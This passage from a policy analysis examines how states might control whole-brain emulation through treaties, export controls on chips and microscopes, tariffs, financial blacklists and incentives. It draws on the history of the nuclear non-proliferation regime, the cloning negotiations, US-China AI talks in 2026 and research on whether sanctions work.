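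In a simple version, each country that restrains itself pays a cost *c* and gives a benefit *b* to every country in the world, including itself. The cost is larger than *b* but much smaller than the total benefit to everyone. The only stable treaty then has a number of members *k* equal to

the smallest whole number that is at least *c* / *b*

With 100 countries, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.5, each country would gain 97.5 if all of them took part. But the stable treaty has only three members, each of which gains 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would lose by restraining themselves and the treaty would collapse, so all three stay. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already gets a benefit of 3 without restraining itself. Barrett concludes that treaties tend to attract many members only when cooperation adds little.

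A minimum-participation clause can improve on this. It delays a treaty's obligations until a certain number of countries, or certain important countries, have ratified. If the minimum is all 100, a country that refuses gives up 97.5 instead of getting a free ride. But the other 99 might go ahead anyway, since they would still gain a lot, and a country that expects this will stay out.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required ratification by 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the restricted chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, and its members also agreed not to trade those chemicals with non-members. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries. The 65th ratification set the starting date, and the US Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which forbids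 all nuclear explosions, requires ratification by 44 listed countries. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have no ratification in place, so the treaty is still not in force three decades later.

For emulation, the threat to abandon a treaty that lacks an important member would be believable, because a ban without the United States or China would give the absent country a head start. The clause should therefore require both countries, along with members that together hold a set share of the world's large computing clusters, as the Montreal Protocol did with chemicals. It could also require Germany and Japan, where leading microscope makers have their headquarters. It should not name more countries than that, because each named country can block the treaty and demand concessions in return for signing. Smaller countries could join later, although any of them might become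 a holdout if it obtained a brain file.

### Two rivals and the spread of the bomb

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the best evidence that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology. In the 1960s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union especially feared a West German bomb. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, showed both countries how quickly the number of nuclear states could grow.

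Talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty stalled for years over an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, which Soviet leaders saw as a way of giving West Germany a share in the weapons. After Washington dropped the plan, the American and Soviet governments presented identical drafts in August 1967. The UN General Assembly endorsed the final text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, once its three sponsors (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and 40 other countries had ratified it.

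The treaty lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman compare the arrangement to collusion between two dominant firms that want to keep others out of the market.

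The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. The treaty has also had serious gaps. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs and never joined, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

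The United States and China might strike a similar bargain over emulation, since neither would want a small state, a company or a criminal group to have a workforce it could copy at will. They could offer other countries medical results from brain research in exchange for a promise not to scan people, just as the nuclear powers offered reactors while keeping their own bombs. Such a treaty would let the two powers emulate people and forbid everyone else to do so, but it would not address a race between them or the treatment of the copies. Other countries would also be harder to persuade. In 1968 most countries could not have built a bomb quickly and gave up little by promising not to, whereas a country that obtained a finished brain file would need only computers to run it.

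### The cloning talks

Human cloning looks like a much easier case for agreement. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, almost every government opposed making cloned babies. No country expected cloning to bring it military power or great wealth. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning, and on 12 December the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a committee to work on it.

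The committee soon split over the cloning of human embryos for medical research, in which scientists would take cells from the embryos without ever starting a pregnancy. France and Germany proposed to ban cloned babies first and leave research for later. The United States, the Vatican, Costa Rica and many other Catholic and developing countries wanted one ban on both, and thought that a treaty against cloned babies alone would seem to approve the destruction of embryos. Britain, China, Belgium and others would not give up the research.

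On 6 November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone discussion of human cloning for two years. The full Assembly shortened the delay to one year that December, but by November 2004 both sides had given up on a treaty and agreed to work on a declaration instead. The legal committee approved one on 18 February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The non-binding declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The United States and Germany voted for it, while Britain, China and France voted against, and several opponents announced they would continue to allow cloning research.

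In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced the first cloned baby. It never offered proof, but the claim made front pages around the world during the talks. Neither camp changed its position despite this warning.

The failure has done little visible harm, because many countries banned reproductive cloning on their own and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human being. The model would predict this for a technology with a very small *T*. With emulation, most governments might agree that nobody should run a copy of a person without permission, but disagree about whether to ban scans of donated brains or models of single brain regions, which could help patients. A coalition that insisted on banning all of these could again end up with nothing binding. It would be safer to begin with whole human brains and state openly that the treaty takes no position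 on the rest.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments included AI in their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. A few days later, President Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards during a state visit to Washington, and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had said that morning that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

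The United States and China still agreed to meet regularly about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the meetings the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026" and kept the ordinary term "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

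The United States and China have widely different ambitions for their dialogue on AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a post from a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster, laid out a fuller agenda for November. The two countries would define what counts as a major risk, settle which incidents they must report and how soon, and bring more countries into the discussion. The post also proposed consequences for a side that failed to report.

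Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more modest plans in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the Americans expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

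Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said in an interview that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

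It is doubtful whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen, and Washington could count that as the exchange. But there is no public confirmation of a separate session, and on 24 November a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round only as planned for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

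The channel is useful in an assurance game, where a prompt warning can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does little in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that is cheating will not report itself. Both sides give up little by making the promise about military decisions, and neither can check that the other keeps it, so the promise is weak evidence of whether they would accept inspectors.

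Emulation is not on any of these agendas. A government could even use it to get around the Shenzhen promise. If a human must approve every major strike, a government might put a copy of a trusted general in charge, running at the speed of the machines it supervises, and argue that the copy is human. The two governments would then have to decide whether an emulation counts as a person or as AI, which their statements leave open.

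### The conditions for emulation

Past negotiations suggest that five things make agreement more likely: a shared fear, rough parity, rules that each side can check, an early start and an alarming event. In May 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missiles, a rule they could check because each could count the other's missiles with its own satellites. The table compares the cases.

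| Case | Shared fear | Parity | Checkable rules | Early start | Warning event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout, nuclear war | Partial | Yes, from a distance | No | Cuban missile crisis | Binding, with underground tests exempt |
| Non-proliferation, 1968 | More nuclear states | Partial | Mostly | Yes, for most countries | China's first bomb | Binding |
| Missile freeze, 1972 | Cost and danger of the race | Yes | Yes, by satellite | No | None | Binding |
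| Cloning, 2005 | Cloned babies only | Hardly mattered | Poorly | Yes | Dolly, then a false alarm | Non-binding |
| Emulation, late 2026 | No | Partial | Scans yes, files no | Yes | None | No talks |

Four cases cannot prove much, especially as three involve the same two rivals and the same kind of weapon. Still, in every case that produced a binding agreement, both sides shared a fear and could mostly check compliance with the rules. Starting early was neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching an agreement.

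Shared fear is the condition most clearly missing for emulation. Few politicians have heard of the technology, and those who have could reasonably worry more about AI. Governments would also have to fear botched or cruel emulation, which would give them a reason to stop everyone, themselves included. A government that fears only a rival's emulation has a reason to hurry.

Parity matters because a government that expects to win a race has little reason to call it off. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −8 and mutual restraint is worth 3. A government that puts its chance of winning at *w* will prefer restraint only if

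3 ≥ 10*w* − 8(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* must be no more than about 61%. Two evenly matched rivals could agree, but not if each privately rates its own chances at 65%. In brain science the two countries are fairly close. American laboratories have led on complete wiring maps, while Fudan University ran the largest brain model, and in 2021 another Chinese team imaged a whole monkey brain within 100 hours, though far too coarsely to trace its connections. In computing they are further apart. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips, and argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead. A government with that view may see a treaty as a way of giving its advantage away. Some thinkers would accept that outcome: Bostrom and Dafoe's paper mentions, as one possible answer to failed coordination, letting a single actor gain a decisive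 lead so that it can stabilise the world. No Chinese government is likely to accept it.

Countries can check whether others follow rules on scanning a brain, but they can hardly check rules on the finished file, so an early start matters more for emulation than it did for missiles, which satellites could count just as well after a thousand of them existed. A rule that would bind everyone equally is also easier to agree to now, because no country has a human scan to hide, no company earns money from emulated workers, and nobody knows who would develop emulation first.

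Governments usually act after a scare, and with emulation the scare may come too late. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline and the test ban within ten months, but by then both sides had been building bombs for over a decade. If the first alarming event is the theft of a human brain file, inspectors will already have lost their best chance. A mouse emulation that could find its way through a maze the original mouse had learned would be a much better warning, because it would be hard to dismiss and would still leave time to control human scanning. On Schons's timetable, that might happen in the 2030s, a decade or so before the first human emulation. If AI speeds up the research as much as some people expect, that gap could shrink to a few months.

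Diplomats could prepare by agreeing on a draft treaty before governments become alarmed. The draft could cover only the scanning of whole human brains, name the United States and China in its participation clause, and delay most inspections until an independent panel confirms a working mouse emulation. Governments that doubt the technology would give up almost nothing by signing, and those that fear it would already have a text to work from. Even this would require Washington to accept some international inspection, which the Trump administration shows no sign of doing. Until that changes, the two governments will probably manage no more than a shared list of incidents worth reporting, to which they could easily add an unauthorised human brain scan.

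## Economic pressure on states that refuse

Even if the United States and China reached an agreement, other governments could still stay out, or sign and cheat. The members could respond with export bans, tariffs, financial penalties or offers of help. Which of these might work depends on what the holdout wants from emulation and how much it needs from the members.

A small haven for brain emulation would sell permissive rules to foreign firms and rich clients, much as tax havens sell secrecy. Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island, already plays a similar role in medicine. Companies there have sold experimental gene therapies that American regulators have not approved. An emulation haven would have to import its chips and microscopes, and its clients would pay through foreign banks, so other countries could cut off both the equipment and the payments.

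A state that has already adapted to sanctions is much harder to influence. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has little legal trade left to lose. Other countries can still try to keep equipment from such a state, or offer it things it lacks.

A major power can retaliate against economic pressure. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China began requiring licenses to export rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and both governments eased some of their restrictions that November. Ordinary sanctions would probably achieve little against either country. The most effective pressure on one of them is the prospect that the other will stop limiting its own work on brain emulation, though a shortage of chips could slow the country that refuses.

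The last kind of holdout is a state that may become a haven because a company moves there to escape its own country's rules. The company's founders, staff and investors usually keep ties to home. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents, wherever they worked, from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips without a licence, and foreign suppliers quickly pulled American staff out of those plants. A similar rule could bar a country's citizens and permanent residents from working on unlicensed human emulation anywhere in the world.

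### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a government would gain *G* from secretly breaking the rules, and outsiders have a chance *p* of catching it. If they do, it loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. Cheating does not pay if

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*

To deter a state, the penalty has to exceed the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, and exceed four times the gain if the chance is 20%.

The formula applies only if a state loses its gain when caught, but a state that hands over a brain file may have kept a copy. If it keeps the gain even when caught, the condition becomes *pF* > *G*, so the penalty must be larger.

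| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the cheat loses its gain | Penalty needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | more than 0.25 × *G* | more than 1.25 × *G* |
| 0.5 | more than *G* | more than 2 × *G* |
| 0.2 | more than 4 × *G* | more than 5 × *G* |
| 0.1 | more than 9 × *G* | more than 10 × *G* |

Detection also doesn't guarantee punishment. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, and vetoes or commercial interests protect half of those, only a quarter of cheats are punished. To deter cheating, the penalty must then exceed three times the gain, even if punished states also lose everything they gained.

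Growth makes the problem worse, because the gain from emulation could compound while the loss from sanctions stays roughly fixed. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, found that sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national output when they worked and 1.6% when they failed, leaving out the extreme case of Iraq. Suppose sanctions cut a holdout's output by a share *s*, and emulation makes its economy grow *r* times as fast each year as it otherwise would (so *r* is 1.04 if emulation adds about 4%). The holdout is back where it would have been without emulation or sanctions after

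*t* = ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln *r*

years. The table compares an economy that doubles every year with one that gets the boost RAND estimated for AI agents, 3.8 percentage points a year. In both cases, the economy would otherwise grow by 2%.

| Output lost to sanctions | Recovered if output doubles yearly | Recovered at RAND's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, the average in successful cases | 18 days | 11 months |
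| 14.3%, Iran under the oil embargo of the early 1950s | 12 weeks | 4 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 19 years |

In the fast case, the holdout's growth would offset the losses from average sanctions in less time than most governments would need to draft them. At RAND's rate, severe sanctions would hurt for years, which gives a ruler time to reconsider. The table also assumes that sanctions don't change the growth rate. But an emulation economy can grow only by adding computers, so a chip embargo would slow its growth. This makes a chip embargo a better weapon against a fast-growing holdout than a general trade ban.

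### Chips and microscopes

*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) distinguishes sanctions, which inflict economic pain until a government changes its mind, from strategic embargoes, which deny an enemy particular goods. An embargo can succeed without changing the government's mind if the goods are hard to replace.

Advanced chips meet that condition for most countries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading chips, and three firms in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the fast memory. The United States has used these bottlenecks against China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

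The 2022 and 2023 limits classed chips mainly by arithmetic speed, which suits AI training much better than emulation. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with less than a sixth of the H100's speed on AI arithmetic but 96 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 80. Because memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, a brain state of 1 petabyte would fit on about 10,400 H20s, compared with 12,500 H100s. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about 7,100 would hold the same brain state. Washington tightened its limits again in November 2026. To restrict emulation, the rules would have to cap total memory and stay unchanged for more than a few months at a time.

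Smugglers get around these rules. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. About 140,000 chips would be enough for seven human emulations. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,300 chips, about a quarter of the number needed for one emulation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was no evidence of diversion, but he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips probably were being smuggled, according to PBS News.

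These leaks matter less for a small haven, which would have to smuggle in a large share of its computing capacity and then find the power for it. But smuggling gets easier as emulations need fewer chips. Once an emulation runs on a hundred chips, a single smuggled crate could hold enough. A holdout could also rent chips abroad. A cloud company would notice a new customer who wanted 20,000 closely linked chips around the clock, but a customer renting a hundred would look like thousands of others.

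China has started to build its own system of export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website or an app, and it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The two countries that matter most could therefore add emulation tools to lists they already keep, without waiting for a treaty. They would have to change the exemptions for public technology, because most emulation research is public and a finished brain file would be just as dangerous if leaked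 online.

Microscopes are harder to control because governments can build their own, so an embargo would mainly delay a state that wanted to move quickly. The members would also have to police their own companies. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. In the early 1980s, a Japanese firm, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, broke its rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The allies discovered the sale only after the machines had arrived.

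### Trade bans on outsiders

Some treaties restrict their members' trade with countries that don't join. The Montreal Protocol is the most successful example. UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces its rules on trade with non-members. From January 1990, members had to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and from January 1993 they had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. They also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and stop subsidising sales of equipment. A non-member could escape the bans if it reported its data and the members agreed that it obeyed the limits.

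Negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of these bans, according to the policy analyst Duncan Brack. Some had mainly wanted to bring more countries into the treaty, while others had wanted to stop chemical companies from moving to countries outside it. An emulation treaty would need to do both. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol, partly because of the bans, but also because substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be affordable and a fund paid much of the cost for poorer countries.

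A ban on trade in scanning services, brain files and emulation software could follow the same model. The exemption for outsiders who comply would also be useful, since a government that dislikes international bodies could keep the rules without signing anything. Goods that emulations help to make would be harder to control. Under the protocol, members had to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, because nobody could tell from a circuit board how a factory had cleaned it. A computer program written by an emulated engineer would look like any other program, so customs officers could hardly stop a holdout from selling the labour of its emulations.

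### A tariff on everything

Taxing all of an outsider's exports would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to work out which goods emulations had helped to make. The economist William Nordhaus proposed such a tariff for climate policy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from what a country does when nobody rewards or punishes it. In the simplest version of the model, country *i* sets a price on its own carbon emissions of

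τᵢ = θᵢ × γ

where γ is the harm that a tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world and θᵢ is the country's share of world output. A country with 2% of world output would charge its own polluters for only 2% of the harm. Averaged across countries of their actual sizes, the price comes to about 12% of what it should be. Voluntary groups do only slightly better because, as Barrett found, they stay small.

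In Nordhaus's club, every member keeps its domestic carbon price above an agreed level and puts the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff would give outsiders a strong incentive to join, according to the Niskanen Center's *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*. In the model, fairly low tariffs can hold a large club together at prices up to about $50. Above that, membership costs more than a modest tariff does. Nobody has tried the full scheme, but *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a similar club, with a surcharge of up to 10% on most imports from outsiders and higher tariffs on carbon-intensive goods.

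For emulation, the tariff would have to cost a holdout more than it gains by refusing. A country that sells goods worth 30% of its output to the club would lose at most about 3% of output under a 10% tariff:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

This might be enough if AI already supplied cheap labour, but it would be far too little if emulation raised growth as much as Shulman expected. The club would also have to include the holdout's main customers. Chatham House, a London research institute, reported that in March 2025 the United States tried to extend its reach by announcing a 25% tariff on any country that bought Venezuelan oil. Such threats can close gaps in the club's coverage, but they also give third countries a reason to trade elsewhere. Hufbauer and colleagues concluded that earlier American attempts to force allies into sanctions on Iran and Libya seriously harmed US interests and never worked.

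### Financial blacklists

Banks can put pressure on a small haven faster than customs officers can. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, reviews countries' laws and publishes lists of countries whose laws fall short. It has no founding treaty and cannot impose fines, but banks then check payments to and from the listed countries more carefully or refuse them.

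In 2000 and 2001 the task force named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. One was Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people that had licensed some 400 banks with no real offices. In December 2001 the task force called on its members to take countermeasures against Nauru. Nauru abolished the banks and came off the list in October 2005, and a year later the list was empty. Listing can be expensive even without countermeasures. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund, studied 89 developing and emerging economies between 2000 and 2017 and found that foreign capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of national output when a country went on the milder "grey" list.

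A control body for emulation could publish a similar list of countries that let firms scan or run human brains without a licence. The list would not need a Security Council vote, and banks could respond within days. A haven that depends on fees from foreigners would probably give in, as Nauru did. But North Korea and Iran have been on the task force's black list for well over a decade, and neither has given up its nuclear programme. The method also depends on the major financial centres, above all New York, so it would fail against a haven that the United States wanted to protect.

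### How often sanctions have worked

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 episodes of sanctions that began between 1914 and 2000. Some had several targets or aims, so they judged 204 outcomes. They gave each outcome up to four points for how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted and up to four for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. By this measure, 70 outcomes (34%) were successes. An outcome could count as a success even if the aim was only partly met and sanctions made a modest contribution. Hufbauer later described these as "tolerant standards" in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*.

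The success rate varied with the demand and the target. Sanctions worked in 51% of cases with modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner, but in about 30% of those that sought a major change of policy. They worked in 46% of cases against friendly countries and 19% against hostile ones, and in 47% against democracies and 28% against autocracies. On these figures, sanctions would be much more likely to work against a democratic ally that hosts an emulation company than against a hostile dictatorship, which is the holdout most people have in mind.

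Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five, or about 4% of all the cases. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the others, through military defeat, the threat of it, or foreign-backed coups and assassinations. In eight the target had made no real concession, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear. One of the 18 concerned a Greek incursion into Bulgaria in 1925, when the League of Nations rejected economic sanctions in favour of a show of naval force.

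Pape counts only cases in which sanctions worked by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues also count cases in which sanctions helped. Pape's count is therefore the better guide to whether sanctions could replace force. The higher figure is more relevant to a coalition that also has military options, although some of the success it attributes to sanctions was due to military force.

Both studies mostly leave out threats that succeeded before anyone imposed sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The target at least partly gave in in 27% of all cases, or 37.5% of those with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises these figures to 41% and 56%. Of the 576 successes under this broader definition, 262 came at the threat stage. However, nearly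 half of all the cases were trade disputes, and a government will give up a tariff more readily than a technology it considers vital.

The studies also differ on whether sanctions work better when several countries impose them. Morgan and colleagues found that targets gave in 51% of the time when several countries imposed sanctions, compared with 31% when one country acted alone. Hufbauer and colleagues found no difference overall, but when the aim was a major policy change, successful cases involved more cooperation than the failed ones. Giving up emulation would usually be a major policy change, so the main trading partners of a state that refused would have to take part.

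The sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the most comprehensive ever against a major economy, show how much it matters when a few trading partners don't join. According to *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025), the sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24% relative to its trade with others. Over the same period, Russian trade with India, China and Turkey grew by more than diversion alone would explain, and this growth may have made up for the losses. Russia's veto also kept the United Nations from imposing its own sanctions.

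### Why the record misses many successes

Figures for imposed sanctions can understate how well sanctions work, because the governments that fear them most tend to back down before anyone imposes them. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 17 that depend on American trade. The other three go ahead and continue despite being sanctioned. A list of imposed sanctions would show three failures and omit the 17 programmes that the threat prevented.

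In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made penalties for seeking nuclear weapons more certain. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, examined countries between 1950 and 2000 and found that after these laws passed, sanctions discouraged states from starting weapons programmes, especially states that depended on the United States, but did not stop programmes already under way. Nearly a dozen countries began such programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the following decades, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

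In 1976, South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium under pressure from the United States and Canada, which threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Pape accepts this case as one of his five successes. He counts the 1976 pressure on Taiwan as a failure because Taiwan went on processing nuclear fuel after promising to stop, and it did not close its weapons programme until 1988. Both countries also relied on American military support, so they stood to lose more than trade, and trade penalties alone might have achieved less.

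Threats work best now, because no country has a human emulation programme to defend. Members could pass laws now that cut off chips and bank access once inspectors confirm an unlicensed scan of a human brain. Automatic penalties would save months of argument, and a government could see what it would lose before it had spent anything. The rule should also be specific. Djankov and Su (2024), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, looked at thirty years of cases and found that sanctions on whole countries work only when their goal is easy to measure. Inspectors could easily measure compliance with "Scan no more than one cubic centimetre of any human brain", but not with "develop neurotechnology responsibly".

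### Iran and North Korea

Iran kept building centrifuges as sanctions tightened. It had run a few hundred when the UN first imposed sanctions in 2006, and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. The United States and the European Union also sanctioned Iran's banks and oil, which cut its oil exports by roughly half. In July 2015, Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) calls the financial sanctions a success, but says most narrowly targeted measures, such as bans on luxury goods, work only about 20% of the time.

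The sanctions helped produce the deal, but the United States also had to accept that Iran could go on enriching a little uranium. In May 2018 President Trump left the agreement and restored American sanctions, although Iran was still complying. Iran learned that it could keep its side of a bargain and still face sanctions. A year later it began to exceed the agreement's limits, and by 2025 the dispute had led to air strikes. American sanctions also addressed other issues, including terrorism and human rights. Chatham House points out that this makes it harder to negotiate relief in return for progress on any one issue.

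North Korea gave up even less. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, and by the end of 2017 the UN had banned most of what it sold abroad, including coal, textiles and seafood. Its recorded exports fell by more than 80% in 2018. The government kept its weapons and made up some of the loss through smuggling, stolen cryptocurrency and help from China. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions episodes lasted more than 13 years on average when a major power supported the target, compared with fewer than six when none did.

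Both governments had years to adapt. A state with a brain file would need far less time, because the file keeps its value under an embargo and every additional chip lets the state run more copies. If threats fail to prevent the first scan, later sanctions will probably do little to recover the file, but they could still limit how many copies the state can run.

### Rewards for staying within the rules

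Members can also raise the cost of cheating by giving other countries something to lose. If a complying state receives a benefit *B* and loses it when caught, the condition becomes

*p*(*F* + *B*) > (1 − *p*)*G*

If a state would gain 4 by violating the controls and has a one-in-five chance of being detected, the penalty and the lost benefit together must exceed 16 to deter it. A benefit worth 6 would lower the required penalty from 16 to 10. Withdrawing a benefit is also easier than organising sanctions, because it doesn't require the Security Council's permission.

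Civilian reactors have played a somewhat similar role under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear technology gives countries skills that are useful for building a bomb, but Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. A country that relies on foreign fuel for its electricity risks blackouts if it is caught cheating and its suppliers cut it off.

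Countries that accepted limits on human scanning could get time on shared microscopes and computers, early access to treatments from brain research, and an explicit right to emulate animals. Ongoing help would be safest because member states could stop it. They could not take back data or instructions, some of which would help a secret project to emulate humans. Staff from many member states could work in a shared laboratory in a neutral country, which would keep most of the sensitive equipment in one place and let them see what colleagues from other countries were learning.

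The Agreed Framework, which North Korea signed with the United States in October 1994, shows the promise and difficulty of such bargains. North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that could supply it with plutonium. In return it was to get two power reactors less suited to making bombs, 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was running, and a gradual easing of sanctions. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) reports that Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits, and that North Korea then began a secret programme to enrich uranium. The first reactor was due in 2003, but builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment programme that year.

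Even so, eight years would be a long time if emulation advances quickly. The control body could avoid some of the trouble by delivering its rewards in small, frequent instalments and putting the money in an independent account before the deal begins, so that a new government in Washington could not withhold it. It could also keep emulation separate from other disputes. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) recommends combining targeted, multilateral sanctions with incentives for Iran and North Korea. Even a generous offer needs sanctions, because without them a government could start a programme just to be paid for stopping it. To discourage this, the largest rewards should go to countries that never started.

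Offers of money and laboratories may not persuade a ruler who wants to live on as an emulation after he dies. The international body could offer to scan him and run the copy in a building it guards, giving the copy no power over his country. He would probably refuse, since power is a large part of what he wants to keep. If he accepted, other rulers would ask for the same.

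## Military pressure on states that refuse

Some rulers would refuse every offer and endure any embargo. Other governments could then threaten or use force to stop them. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a state from starting something, such as "begin scanning a human brain and we will bomb the plant". Compellence is a threat meant to make a state stop or undo what it is already doing, such as "close the plant and hand over the scans, or we will bomb it". Physical prevention means destroying the plant. It can work even if the owner would never give in to a threat, but it fails if the attackers miss something, and they could easily miss a computer file that holds a scan.

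### The promise inside a threat

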